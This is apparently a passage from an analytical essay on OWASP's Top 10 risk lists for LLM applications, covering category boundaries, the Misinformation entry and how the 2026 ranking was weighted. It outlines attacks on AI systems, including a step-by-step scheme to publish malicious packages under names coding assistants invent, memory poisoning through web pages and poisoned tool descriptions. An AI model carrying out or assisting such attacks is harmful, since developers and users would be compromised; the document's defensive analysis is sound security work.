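Memory poisoning and tool interfaces each had an estimated rank of 16th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to the threats being new, and argue that expert opinion should count for more in such cases if the list exists to warn people. The incident data alone probably did not keep them off the list. OWASP weighted the vote at 75% and incidents at 25%. Averaging the ranks with those weights gives 7 for memory poisoning and 9.25 for tool interfaces, both better than the 10.25 for Misinformation, which stayed on the list. This is only a rough check, because OWASP combined scores instead of ranks.

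A third candidate, Weaponized LLM Abuse, showed the opposite pattern, with 863 incidents but only 17th place in the vote. Lambros and Wilson think experts ranked it low because most of the cases involve someone using AI to do harm, without any exploitable weakness in an LLM. That would justify leaving it off a list of application risks, but it doesn't apply to memory poisoning or tool interfaces.

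### Components and actors

The most likely reason for leaving those two out is a boundary that OWASP drew explicitly in 2026. According to Invicti and Respan, the LLM list covers models that serve as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools they can call, memory they carry between sessions, and the ability to affect other systems. Memory and tools therefore both belong on the agentic list, although Lambros and Wilson don't apply this boundary to either candidate by name.

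OWASP's agentic list, published in December 2025, eight months before the new LLM edition, already had entries for both risks. They are ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, and ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes as using legitimate access to tools for illegitimate ends, for instance through poisoned tool descriptions.

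The LLM list still overlaps with the agentic list, however. Excessive Agency, third in 2026, is largely about what a model can do with tools. Prompt Injection now includes injections that persist in an assistant's memory, according to Respan. If a web page plants a false note in an assistant's memory and the assistant acts on it a week later, a tester could file this under LLM01:2026 or ASI06, and perhaps LLM05:2026 as well. Dividing the risks between two lists has turned some of the overlap within one list into overlap between the two.

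It will also matter more each year if Wilson is right that AI is moving from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. Fewer applications will then use a model only as a component, and OWASP will have to decide how much material about agents to keep in the LLM list.

Accounts differ on which list a company should use once its model acts as an agent. Mend.io says readers are meant to move to the agentic list, while Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* says they should use both. Invicti and Respan also report that OWASP wants people to read the two together. Using both is safer, because an agent's output can still contain code that a browser or database will run, and someone has to check it.

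The boundary is easier to apply than many of the distinctions within the list, because a company can usually check which side an application is on. Mend.io suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to. Engineers are more likely to agree on those answers than on whether a leaked prompt is Hidden Context Exposure or Sensitive Information Disclosure.

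## From overreliance to misinformation

In 2025, OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation. The new title moved the subject from people's conduct to the model's answers, though OWASP kept several of the old examples and most of the advice. The 2026 edition kept the title but changed the definition again.

### Three definitions

According to OWASP's 2023 entry *LLM09*, overreliance can occur when a model presents wrong information authoritatively. Damage follows when "people or systems" trust that information without checking it. OWASP lists misinformation among the possible results, along with security breaches and legal problems.

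OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* instead defines the risk as a model producing false or misleading information that appears credible, so an answer can meet the definition before anyone has read it. Overreliance becomes "a related issue" that makes the effects worse.

The 2026 definition also requires the answer to be credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Respan explains that the risk comes more from something downstream trusting the model than from the model being wrong. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, uses almost the same wording. This is close to the 2023 idea of overreliance. OWASP took reliance out of the title in 2025 and put it back into the definition in 2026, with much more attention to software that relies on a model.

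| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Overreliance | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| What the model does | States wrong information with authority | Produces false or misleading information | Produces incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output |
| What makes it a risk | People or systems trust it unchecked | It appears credible, and users' trust makes it worse | It is credible enough to sway a person, a workflow or an agent |
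| Prominent advice | Monitor and review outputs | Retrieve verified information for the model to use | Ground outputs in current, authoritative sources and verify claims before acting |

### How the advice changed

OWASP changed the advice less than the title. It recommended eight measures in both 2023 and 2025, and six are essentially the same: fine-tuning, checks against outside sources, automatic validation, warnings about the model's limits, careful interface design and secure coding rules. The 2025 edition dropped the suggestions to split complex tasks among several agents and to compare several answers to the same prompt.

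One of the two additions, retrieval-augmented generation, fits the new title because it has the model answer from verified documents instead of its training alone. OWASP now lists it first. The other addition, user training, concerns users' conduct more directly than anything in the 2023 advice. OWASP also wants companies to train human reviewers to avoid overreliance, so overreliance still has a large place in the entry even though it is no longer the title.

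The 2026 advice moves further towards grounding and verification. Grounding makes false answers less common. An airline's chatbot given the current refund policy is less likely to invent one, though it can still misread the policy. Verification is meant to catch the errors that remain. SecureFlag advises having the application check the current facts in an authoritative source, rather than rely on the conversation, before an agent pays a refund, deletes something or changes a permission.

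Infosecurity Magazine summarises OWASP's advice as making sure that the LLM verifies claims before it acts, but a model that checks its own claims can repeat its mistake. Mend.io, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, argues that a checker from the same model family shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the output. Checking a claim about an order against the company's database avoids that problem.

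### An invented package name

Coding assistants sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. OWASP used this in 2023 as a scenario for Overreliance, in which a developer trusts the suggestion and installs a malicious package. The 2025 version, under Misinformation, also explains how a nonexistent package can become a malicious one.

1. An attacker experiments with popular coding assistants and notes which nonexistent packages they often recommend.
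2. The attacker publishes malicious code under one of those names in a widely used repository.
3. A developer asks an assistant for help, gets that name and installs the package.
4. The attacker's code runs inside the developer's software, where it can open a backdoor or steal data.

The attack depends on repetition, because an attacker gains little from registering an invented package name unless the assistant suggests it to many developers. Neither edition of the entry gives a figure for how often assistants invent packages or repeat the same invented name, so the scenario is evidence that the attack is possible but little evidence of how common it is.

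The two titles suggest different fixes. Under Overreliance, the developer should have checked the package before installing it. Under Misinformation, the assistant should not have invented the name, and a company might connect the assistant to a list of real packages or have a program check that each suggested package exists.

Checking that the package exists stops the installation only until an attacker publishes a package with that name. The assistant's suggestion is then no longer false in the narrow sense, but the developer is still installing a stranger's code because an assistant mentioned it. "Overreliance" describes that mistake better than "misinformation". A list of approved packages would prevent the attack under either title.

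Other entries in the 2026 list could also claim the case:

| Entry | Its claim | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | The assistant invented the name | Limit suggestions to approved packages |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | The package is malicious | Check the publisher and scan the code |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | An agent installs packages without asking | Require approval for new packages |
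| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | A tool runs the assistant's installation command unchecked | Validate the command before running it |

Misinformation and Supply Chain apply whether a person or software installs the package, while Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling apply only if software does. Prompt Injection fits poorly because the developer's assistant never reads any text from the attacker in OWASP's scenario. Most of the overlap arises because the entries describe successive steps, and a tester could record them in order. If a company has to choose one, Supply Chain is probably the most practical, since the finding would go to the people who decide which packages developers may use.

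### What the old title did better

The package case supports a more general objection to replacing "overreliance" with "misinformation". An application developer can make misinformation rarer but can't stop a model from ever being wrong. The developer can, however, reduce overreliance by deciding which answers somebody has to check before anyone acts on them.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre still uses the older framing, which treats overreliance as a separate risk, and its advice is concrete enough that an auditor could check whether a company has followed it. It recommends that a person review high-impact outputs, such as advice to customers or changes to a system, and that staff check answers affecting safety, money or a legal position with a qualified person or trusted source. It also recommends links to original documents so that staff can easily check summaries, and it warns against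 letting a model's response automatically trigger a payment, an email or a script.

The older term also appears in material about the newer list. In 2026 slides on agentic AI, published on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website, Sotiropoulos describes misinformation as one of the risks but still says that improper output handling "differs from Overreliance".

The 2023 title, "Overreliance", had problems too. It seems to put the blame on the user, which is unfair if a company gives patients a diagnostic chatbot and no way to check its answers. OWASP evidently didn't intend this, because in its first example the fault lies with a system designed "without proper checks and balances". The title also implies that some reliance is acceptable, and the entry doesn't specify how much.

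"Misinformation" has a different drawback, since people also use it for falsehoods that humans spread. *New sources of inaccuracy*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, distinguishes AI hallucinations (plausible but made-up output) from human misinformation on technical and conceptual grounds. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has made an error, whereas someone who uses AI to fake a politician's speech has got the output they wanted. Fixing the chatbot's error requires better grounding and checks, which would do nothing about the fake speech. This ambiguity matters a great deal for OWASP's incident data.

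### Security or quality?

Harang thinks misinformation is "not really strictly a security issue". He doesn't dispute the content of the 2025 entry, and he agrees that developers and users need to know about the problem and explain it to the people who depend on them. But he doesn't think it belongs in a list of security risks, and in his closing recommendations he tells readers to skim the entry.

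Several of OWASP's own examples support him. The 2025 entry cites a traveller's successful lawsuit against Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot, court cases that ChatGPT made up, and chatbots that presented settled medical questions as open. None of these involved a break-in. OWASP also describes a scenario in which patients sue a company over its inaccurate diagnostic chatbot, and acknowledges that this "safety and security breakdown" needed no malicious attacker. The 2023 entry also included accidental plagiarism, which is even further from security, but the 2025 edition dropped it.

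However, the lack of an attacker is a poor reason to exclude the entry. Excessive Agency, an entry Harang recommends, also covers failures without an attacker, and misinformation can involve an attacker. The person who registers the invented package is one, as is the person in one of the 2023 scenarios who feeds misleading information to a news organisation's model so that it spreads disinformation. SecureFlag adds that attackers can make ordinary-looking claims to get a model to assert something false.

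An alternative test is whether the false answer leads to something the application's security rules are supposed to prevent, such as malicious code on a company's computers or unauthorized access. By this test, the package attack is a security problem. The diagnostic chatbot is a safety problem, possibly a much worse one, and the invented court cases are a problem of quality and professional care. Because the entry includes all three, Harang's objection is right about much of it.

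### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

Defenders of the entry reply that more and more software acts on what a model produces. OWASP warns in the 2026 document, as quoted by Invicti, that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when the answer drives a decision or a tool call. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a codebase and reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. That is more a waste of time than a breach of security. SecureFlag gives better examples: an unauthorised refund, a wrongly granted permission and a skipped safety check.

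Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, and the agent accepts the claim and issues a refund. Paying refunds of this size is the agent's job, so its permissions are not excessive. The payment request is correctly formatted, so a check for malformed or dangerous output would pass it. The customer's message contains no hidden instruction for a filter to find. The only fault is that the customer's claim is false, since the courier's record shows that the parcel arrived.

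The shop can prevent the loss by having the application look up the delivery record before paying. The same lookup would help if the customer had been honest and the model had confused two orders. This seems to be the best argument for a separate entry. Most of the advice in the neighbouring entries concerns what a model may do or whether its output is safe to run, and a false statement can pass both kinds of check. Excessive Agency comes closest to covering this case, because its advice includes a separate check on privileged requests.

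The argument supports a narrower entry than the one OWASP published. It justifies covering software that acts on unverified claims, and perhaps people who do the same at work, but not every convincing falsehood. SecureFlag narrows the entry differently, leaving prompt injection and data poisoning to their own categories even when they cause the false statement, and reserving this one for "the resulting failure mode". That makes the boundary clearer but defines the entry by its consequence, which critics of the new title dislike.

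### Second in the incident record, thirteenth in the vote

Misinformation also produced the widest gap between OWASP's two sources of evidence. Lambros and Wilson estimate that it ranked second by incidents among the 20 candidates for the 2026 list, with a plausible range of first to fifth. Experts ranked it thirteenth, with a range of ninth to sixteenth. Lambros and Wilson put the probability that the two sources disagree at 99%.

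Many readers take this to mean that practitioners underestimate the danger. Invicti suspects that teams are still thinking of chatbots when they should be thinking of agents, and calls the entry's rise of two places "probably still conservative". Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that misinformation appears often in the record because wrong answers now feed directly into tools and code. Invicti quotes the 2026 document as claiming, of wrong answers that drive a decision or a tool call, that "the record says that failure lands more often than the vote assumes".

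The incident data only weakly supports that claim. Lambros and Wilson trace the high rank to a large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC, the source of the corpus's AI-harm records. Deepfakes can do serious damage, but they are not cases of software acting on a model's mistake, and many don't come from a language model. Lambros and Wilson also caution that the 99% figure measures disagreement, not how underrated the risk is.

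It is also unclear which candidate these incidents belonged to. Three of them had overlapping definitions:

- *Misinformation* covered output that is false or misleading.
- *Weaponized LLM Abuse* covered an adversary's use of AI as a weapon.
- *Cross-Modal Safety Bypass* covered attacks that run through images, video or audio.

Lambros and Wilson point out that a deepfake video spreading political disinformation fits Misinformation, Cross-Modal Safety Bypass and Weaponized LLM Abuse. Each incident in the corpus could have only one label, so any classifier bias towards one of these categories raised its count and lowered the other two. The classifier tended to put too many incidents under Misinformation and Cross-Modal Safety Bypass. Because OWASP left Weaponized LLM Abuse off the published list and merged cross-modal attacks into Prompt Injection, the same video could count towards Misinformation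 (the seventh entry), Prompt Injection (the first) or no entry at all.

Lambros and Wilson tried to correct the counts for labelling errors, but they hadn't measured the classifier's precision on the AI-harm records. All 323 classifications they checked by hand came from the security databases, so they had to treat every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely there. Under that assumption, if the classifier put 100 AI-harm records under Misinformation, 10 correct labels would be as likely as 90.

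The correction for missed incidents is even less reliable. For 16 of the 20 candidates, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of what share of true AI-harm cases the classifier found, so they assumed about 1%. At that rate, each correctly labelled record represents roughly 100 incidents. If Misinformation is one of the 16, a few dozen records could produce a very large estimate. Even if it isn't, its rank depends on comparison with candidates whose estimates use that assumption. The range of first to fifth accounts for uncertainty about error rates, but it can't account for incidents that fit several definitions equally well.

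The experts' low ranking is also hard to interpret. Lambros and Wilson think overlap with the other two candidates may have contributed. An expert might also have ranked Misinformation low because they thought false answers seldom cause much damage, or because they thought, as Harang does, that false answers cause plenty of damage but belong on a different list. The vote doesn't distinguish between these two opinions, and only the first conflicts with a high count of incidents.

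A better count would separate cases where a model was wrong from cases where a person used AI to deceive, and would record whether a person or software acted on the error. Two people could read the 342 AI-harm records in a few days. If each record could have several labels, they would not have to choose between the three candidates. Lambros and Wilson expect Misinformation to be the entry most likely to move if the corpus is measured better.

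## What the ranking is based on

OWASP ranked the 2023 and 2025 lists by vote. In 2026 it added the incident data that put Misinformation near the top. But it gave the vote three times as much weight, so the order still depends mainly on who voted and what OWASP asked them.

### The votes for 2023 and 2025

The 2023 list came out of several rounds of voting. OWASP calls the result the ten "most critical" vulnerabilities but gives no measure of how critical each one is.

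The 2025 process took longer. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that more than 100 people had answered an early survey about the existing list and possible additions. In a June newsletter, OWASP (2024) put 34 candidates to a vote. Some were near-duplicates, including two on system prompts and two on exhausting a system's resources. The organisers planned to merge and cut candidates before a second vote "for Ranking", according to the timetable OWASP (2024) published in July. Twelve candidates were left by October, and OWASP (2024) invited each voter to choose ten.

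Voters who choose ten of 12 entries mostly reveal which two they would leave out. Suppose 100 people vote, and 95 of them include Prompt Injection while 93 include Supply Chain. Prompt Injection ranks higher, but nobody has said that it is the worse risk. If OWASP ranked the entries by counting such choices, small differences near the top mean very little. A ballot asking voters to rank their ten choices would have been more informative.

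OWASP also asked companies and researchers for data in the summer of 2024, and Wilson had promised a new focus on using it. Mend.io notes that OWASP still did not rank the 2025 list by how often attackers exploit each risk.

### Twenty-nine respondents and hundreds of experts

For the 2026 list, OWASP (2026) invited readers of its February newsletter to take a survey. Lambros and Wilson report that about 29 respondents scored each candidate on importance. Public accounts give much larger numbers, but they count other things:

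- OWASP credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with developing the 2026 edition. Developing it includes writing and reviewing the text.
- IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*, an announcement for a talk on the 2025 list, mentions more than 600 contributors in 18 countries. They contributed to the GenAI Security Project as a whole.
- The project's 30,000 members, in OWASP's press release, are its members on LinkedIn.

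These figures are compatible with 29 survey respondents, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attaches a larger figure to the vote. It justifies the vote's heavy weight by saying that a year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. OWASP may have encouraged this confusion, since ReversingLabs reports that the 2026 document describes hundreds of practitioners giving their views on what matters most. Unless OWASP held a second, larger vote that Lambros and Wilson don't mention, three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from about 29 people's scores.

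A vote by twenty-nine people can be enough to establish a near-consensus. Lambros and Wilson give Prompt Injection a plausible range of first to second place, but their ranges are wider further down the list.

The larger uncertainty is whether the respondents resemble the people who use the list, because those who saw the invitation chose whether to answer. In Gartner's undated poll *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, 169 participants said which of the 2023 entries concerned them most for the immediate future. Insecure Output Handling came first with 40%, and Prompt Injection came seventh with 13%. The percentages add up to 178, so participants could evidently choose more than one entry. The poll shows how much the order can change with the voters and the question, but it doesn't show that OWASP's respondents were wrong.

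### How the 2026 method works

Lambros and Wilson describe their paper as an exploratory analysis, not an official OWASP document. They ran the five-step analysis before publication, and OWASP's final order fits their results.

1. *Score importance.* Survey respondents score each of the 20 candidates, and the scores give each candidate a median rank.
2. *Estimate incident rates.* Language models sort the incident records, and a statistical model corrects each candidate's count for labelling errors.
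3. *Use a common scale.* The analysts convert the vote ranks and incident rates to z-scores, which measure how far a value lies above or below the average in units of the typical spread.
4. *Combine the two.* The vote score counts for 0.75 and the incident score for 0.25.
5. *Repeat.* The vote ranks and incident rates are both uncertain, so a computer draws a plausible value for each, calculates the order and starts again. After 16,000 draws, every entry has a spread of positions.

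The correction in the second step uses two error rates. It should lower an entry's count when some of the incidents filed there don't belong (low precision) and raise it when the models missed incidents that do. Suppose the models file 100 incidents under an entry, but only 80 belong there, and those 80 are half of all the incidents that do. Removing the 20 wrong ones leaves 80, and doubling that gives 160. Lambros and Wilson write at one point that entries with low precision get large upward corrections, which makes sense only if the models also missed many incidents.

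An invented example shows the last two steps. Entry A scores 1.6 in the vote and −0.2 on incidents, so its combined score is 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 1.15. Entry B scores 1.0 and 1.4, which gives 1.10, so A is ahead. In the next draw, B's incident score is 1.8, which raises its total to 1.20 and puts it ahead. If A led in 55% of the draws and B in 45%, a printed list would still have to place one above the other.

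The vote alone determines the rank of three entries: Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate what share of the true incidents the models had found for these entries. The vote's average weight across the ten published entries is therefore 82.5%, compared with 75% for each of the other seven. Unbounded Consumption rose the most in the 2026 edition, from tenth to sixth, and its score used no incident data.

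### What counts as an incident

About 95% of the labelled records come from databases of software vulnerabilities. Such a record shows that somebody found a flaw, but not necessarily that anyone used it in an attack. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number, although Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. OWASP's phrase "real-world AI security incidents" suggests something closer to a list of attacks.

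Classifying the records is also difficult. Besides the main corpus, Lambros and Wilson classified 46 AI-agent incidents collected by another OWASP team. Their classification reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

Miessler argues in *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science* that careful arithmetic can't make the data behind OWASP's lists in general representative, because the companies that submit vulnerability data find what their business and training lead them to look for, and report it in different ways. The 2026 corpus uses public databases instead of company submissions, but these have their own bias, since they mostly record flaws in published software that somebody examined and reported.

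This is a good reason to give the incident data a small weight, and the project leads give a similar one. According to ReversingLabs, they wanted a system in which the data could move an entry by a tier when the gap was wide, but one noisy year couldn't override the practitioners. Their reason explains why the weight is below one half better than it explains why they chose exactly one quarter.

Prompt Injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth by incidents, while Misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote and second by incidents. Their order depends on how the vote and the incident data are weighted. In a rough check that averages ranks instead of scores, Prompt Injection stays ahead if the vote has more than about 45% of the weight, so trusting the incident data slightly more than the vote would reverse the two.

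### How much of the order the analysis supports

The vote and the incident data agree only weakly. Lambros and Wilson measured the agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and got 0.20, not far above chance. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings could be unrelated or could agree moderately well. The interval is wide partly because only 17 of the 20 candidates could be compared.

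Combining the two signals still produces a ranking, but one with fewer steps than the published numbers suggest.

| Published place | Entries | What the 16,000 draws support |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure | Each is almost certainly in the top three (99% and 95% of draws), but their order depends on the method |
| 3–5 | Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning | Their ranges overlap |
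| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | It reaches the top five in about a third of draws |
| 7–10 | Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Improper Output Handling | Each reaches the top five in fewer than one draw in 20, and the draws don't separate them |

The analysts also tried a simpler method that combines only the ranks. It put Sensitive Information Disclosure first, ahead of Prompt Injection, so they call the two co-leaders. OWASP lists Prompt Injection first.

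The analysis also leaves the last four unranked, because neighbouring positions differ by only a fraction of a place. OWASP numbers them anyway, and many readers have since found meaning in the numbers. Mend.io presents Misinformation's move from ninth to seventh as a rise based on evidence, despite the vote, but both places are among the four that the analysis can't separate. Improper Output Handling did drop out of the top five, but the data don't show that it belongs in tenth place rather than seventh.

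Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust", because four other language models and a check against human labels did not change the result. Those tests concern how incidents were labelled. The original labels ordered the categories in the human-checked sample much as the reviewer did (a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 means identical order), and none of the other models did reliably better. This is useful evidence that a different classifier would not rearrange the incident ranking. It can't show that the 29 respondents judged the risks correctly, because relabelling incidents doesn't affect their scores.

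### The "defense effect"

Prompt Injection ranks twelfth by incidents, which needs explaining if it is the greatest risk. The 2026 document, as quoted by Invicti, attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop injection and so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as concluding that the public count "understates the risk".

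A low count can have several causes, and each leads to different predictions. Effective prevention could be one of them. A city with good fire regulations may have few fires, and it would be foolish to abolish the regulations because fires are rare.

| Why public records contain few injection cases | What better data would show |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attempts | Many attempts, with a much lower success rate where defences are stronger |
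| Few attackers try | Few attempts for the number of applications that read untrusted text |
| Successful attacks go unrecorded | Many more cases in companies' private records than in public ones |
| Analysts file the cases under other entries | A higher count once each case can have several labels |

There is some evidence for the last two. Lambros has pointed out that injection flaws often don't fit the format of a CVE record. In the GitHub sample, the number of injection cases falls from 18 to five if each case is counted only under the last step that failed. The incident corpus allowed only one label per case. The correction for missed incidents can't fully fix this, because the human reviewer also had to choose one label.

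Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. This complicates the defence effect, because something other than the models' detection must then be preventing the incidents. It could be the software around the model, such as a rule that a person must approve each payment. In that case, attacks would often manipulate the model without doing damage, and a company's logs should contain many injected instructions that led to a blocked action.

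Companies could test this without revealing individual attacks. They would need to report how many requests exposed a model to untrusted text, how many injection attempts they detected, how many changed the model's behaviour, and how many caused harm. They would also have to send the same test attacks to applications with and without each defence, because logs miss undetected attempts. If 10,000 identical attempts succeeded 20 times against defended applications and 900 times against similar undefended ones, that would strongly support the idea that defences reduce successful attacks. If the success rates were nearly the same, defences could not explain the low count.

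OWASP's ranking included no such measurements, and OWASP explained other gaps differently. Lambros and Wilson attribute the low number of memory poisoning incidents to the threat being new. Both explanations are plausible, but the analysts offered them after seeing the results, and analysts can explain away almost any low count if they don't need separate evidence.

Even if the defence effect were confirmed, the list's authors would still have to choose between ranking risks as they stand without protection and ranking what remains after companies have protected themselves. Incident counts are closer to the remaining risk. A team building its first application has no protection yet, so it needs to know how dangerous injection would be without any, and ranking injection first makes good sense for that team. A company that already limits what its model can do might reduce its risk more by spending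 the next month on something else.

### Importance and frequency are not severity

Neither the survey nor the corpus measures how much damage a risk does. Survey respondents scored "importance", which could mean how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, how neglected the problem is, or how much a newcomer needs to hear about it. The corpus counts cases, so a minor flaw that nobody exploited counts as much as the theft of a million customer records.

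Suppose one entry has 200 incidents a year with an average loss of $5,000, and another has ten with an average loss of $500,000. The first is 20 times as frequent, but the second costs $5 million a year in total, compared with $1 million for the first. A ranking by frequency would put them in the wrong order for a company trying to limit its losses.

Measuring severity would require a record of the harm in each case, such as money lost, people affected, hours of downtime or physical injury. These harms have no obvious common unit, so someone would have to decide how to weigh a leaked medical history against hours of downtime. The sample would also have to be large enough to include rare disasters, which can outweigh all the other cases. Losses from an attack like EchoLeak, which touches five entries, would have to be assigned to those entries somehow. Counting the full loss under all five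 would exaggerate the total, while splitting it equally would be arbitrary.

A single severity figure for an entry can also be misleading. Cases of Hidden Context Exposure range in severity from informational to critical, so an average would not accurately describe either a harmless leaked prompt or one that gives an attacker control of a server.

OWASP has a separate project for scoring vulnerabilities, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Invicti lists it among nine outside frameworks to which the 2026 edition maps its entries. It suits a flaw in a particular application, where a tester can find out what data and tools an attacker could reach. It can help a company decide which of two findings to fix first, even when both fall under the same entry. But the ranking formula contains only the vote and the incident rates, so an entry's place isn't a severity score, even though the entries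 are mapped to AIVSS.

OWASP could bring severity into the ranking by scoring a random sample of cases from each entry and publishing the full range of scores. Many CVE and GitHub records already have a severity score under CVSS, an older general system, and those scores would be an easy place to start. Outsiders would struggle to match them to the published corpus, because its records have internal identifiers that don't link back to the source databases, but the project could presumably do so. The scores would describe how bad a flaw could be, so they still wouldn't show how much harm it had caused.

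### How merging categories changes the ranking

An entry's rank also depends on how much OWASP puts in it. When OWASP folds a narrow risk into a broader entry, the 2026 method adds their incident rates and gives the broader entry the better of their two vote ranks. Folding therefore can't worsen either of the entry's own inputs, and it often improves one or both.

The numbers in this example are invented:

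| Category | Vote rank | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad entry, before the merger | 6 | 30 |
| Narrow risk | 4 | 25 |
| Rival entry | 5 | 40 |
| Broad entry, after absorbing the narrow risk | 4 | 55 |

Before the merger, the rival scores higher than the broad entry on both measures, so it ranks higher however the measures are weighted. The merger reverses the order on both measures, even though no attack has become more common and no respondent has changed their mind.

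Adding the incidents is reasonable, since they all belong to the combined entry. The rule for votes is harder to justify, because people who ranked the narrow risk fourth may have considered the rest of the broad entry unimportant, and nobody scored the combination. Asking respondents to score the merged entries would solve this but would require a second survey.

An entry with better inputs may not rank higher, because the common scale shifts and other entries may absorb risks too. Improper Output Handling absorbed insecure code written by AI assistants and still finished last. Data and Model Poisoning could benefit only through the vote, because the method doesn't count its incidents.

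Prompt Injection was already first in the vote, so only its incident ranking could improve. It ranked twelfth by incidents before the category was expanded to include attacks through images, audio and video. The final ranking may therefore count some deepfakes as prompt injection, although the correction for labelling errors should have reduced this effect.

Similar choices shaped the 2025 list. In the July 2024 newsletter, editor Krishna Sankar suggested covering system prompt leaks by adding material to three existing entries, which would have left the subject without a rank of its own. OWASP instead gave it a separate entry, which ranked seventh.

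Broad entries would keep this advantage even if OWASP ranked by severity, if it measured severity as total loss, because they collect more losses as well as more incidents. Ranking by average loss would avoid that problem but favour narrow entries that contain a few very severe cases. OWASP could instead recalculate the list under several reasonable ways of merging and splitting the candidate entries. If an entry stayed near the top each time, its rank would not be due to breadth alone.

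## The defence: a list for awareness, not a taxonomy

On its repository page, OWASP calls the LLM list "a standard awareness document" and asks readers not to confuse it with other frameworks, including OWASP's own. OWASP says it wants a guide that people can understand and adopt. If that is the purpose, critics who object to overlapping entries are applying a rule that OWASP never accepted.

### The case for a short, untidy list

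Speed was one reason for the design. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, published before the first edition, Steve Wilson said software teams had so little guidance that "the most important thing is to get something out" covering the main threats and the best ways to reduce them. His team had an eight-week plan. The web list, whose format Wilson borrowed, similarly began as a response to a lack of guidance. According to the O'Reilly chapter, Jeff Williams wrote its first version in 2001 as an accessible resource for developers, most of whom had little idea how to secure a web application. Agreeing on a sorting principle first would have delayed the LLM list, and the team might have picked a poor one, since researchers had barely begun to analyse root causes.

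Wilson's public case is mostly about speed and accessibility, but a defender can extend it to the features critics dislike. Ten titles fit on one slide, and a developer can remember most of them. Some titles name harms because managers recognise harms more easily than coding mistakes.

Overlap between categories also matters less in teaching than in counting. An incident that fits two categories can distort statistics, but a developer who reads the same advice twice loses little time. A developer who reads only the Excessive Agency entry still learns to limit a model's permissions and to ask for approval before sensitive actions, which OWASP also recommends under Prompt Injection.

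The list worked this way for Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, who took a priority from it without having to classify anything. He told ReversingLabs that if he were a developer using the 2026 edition, he would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, so the list does reach people. Downloads measure demand, though, and a study of whether readers go on to build safer applications would be better evidence that the list works as an awareness document.

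### The appendix of nine frameworks

Defenders of the list also argue that anyone who needs a detailed classification can get it elsewhere. The 2025 edition linked to other frameworks in each entry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new edition replaces these links with an appendix that maps all ten entries to nine frameworks.

| Framework | What a reader can look up there |
|---|---|
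| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' goals and methods against AI systems |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' goals and methods against conventional computer systems |
| MITRE CWE | Types of software flaw |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation can manage AI risk |
| NIST AI 600-1 | How to apply NIST's framework to generative AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Safeguards that an organisation can adopt |
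| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of models that act through tools |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security | Risks to data in generative AI systems |
| OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System | How severe a particular vulnerability is |

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes all nine frameworks as external, but three are OWASP's own. The appendix cites a fixed version of each framework, so a reference keeps its meaning when MITRE or NIST revises a document. However, the mapping gradually goes out of date, and a reader who opens a single entry no longer finds the links there.

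The appendix supports the defence because it separates functions that critics want the ten titles to serve at once. A tester can take the type of flaw from CWE, the attacker's method from ATLAS and the severity from the scoring system, and use the OWASP entry only as a heading. But the tester still has to investigate the cause of a leak before choosing among the CWE records.

It also makes the list more attractive for a purpose beyond awareness. Invicti recommends the appendix to anyone who has to fit AI risks into a compliance programme. In September 2026 OWASP promoted a separate Industry Framework Crosswalk, which connects its guidance to security, risk and compliance frameworks. An organisation that follows these links may well end up using the ten entries as the top level of its own classification.

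### Assessments from Japan and from Cisco

Kiribuchi and colleagues credit the list with practicality and clarity, and accept that its purpose is limited. They write that because OWASP doesn't set out to classify attackers' techniques in detail, readers learn little from the list about what an attacker must be able to do or how the attacks work technically. Its focus on language models also makes it less useful for other AI systems, such as image classifiers. They offer their own classification as a complement to the list, which is the role such work should have according to the defence.

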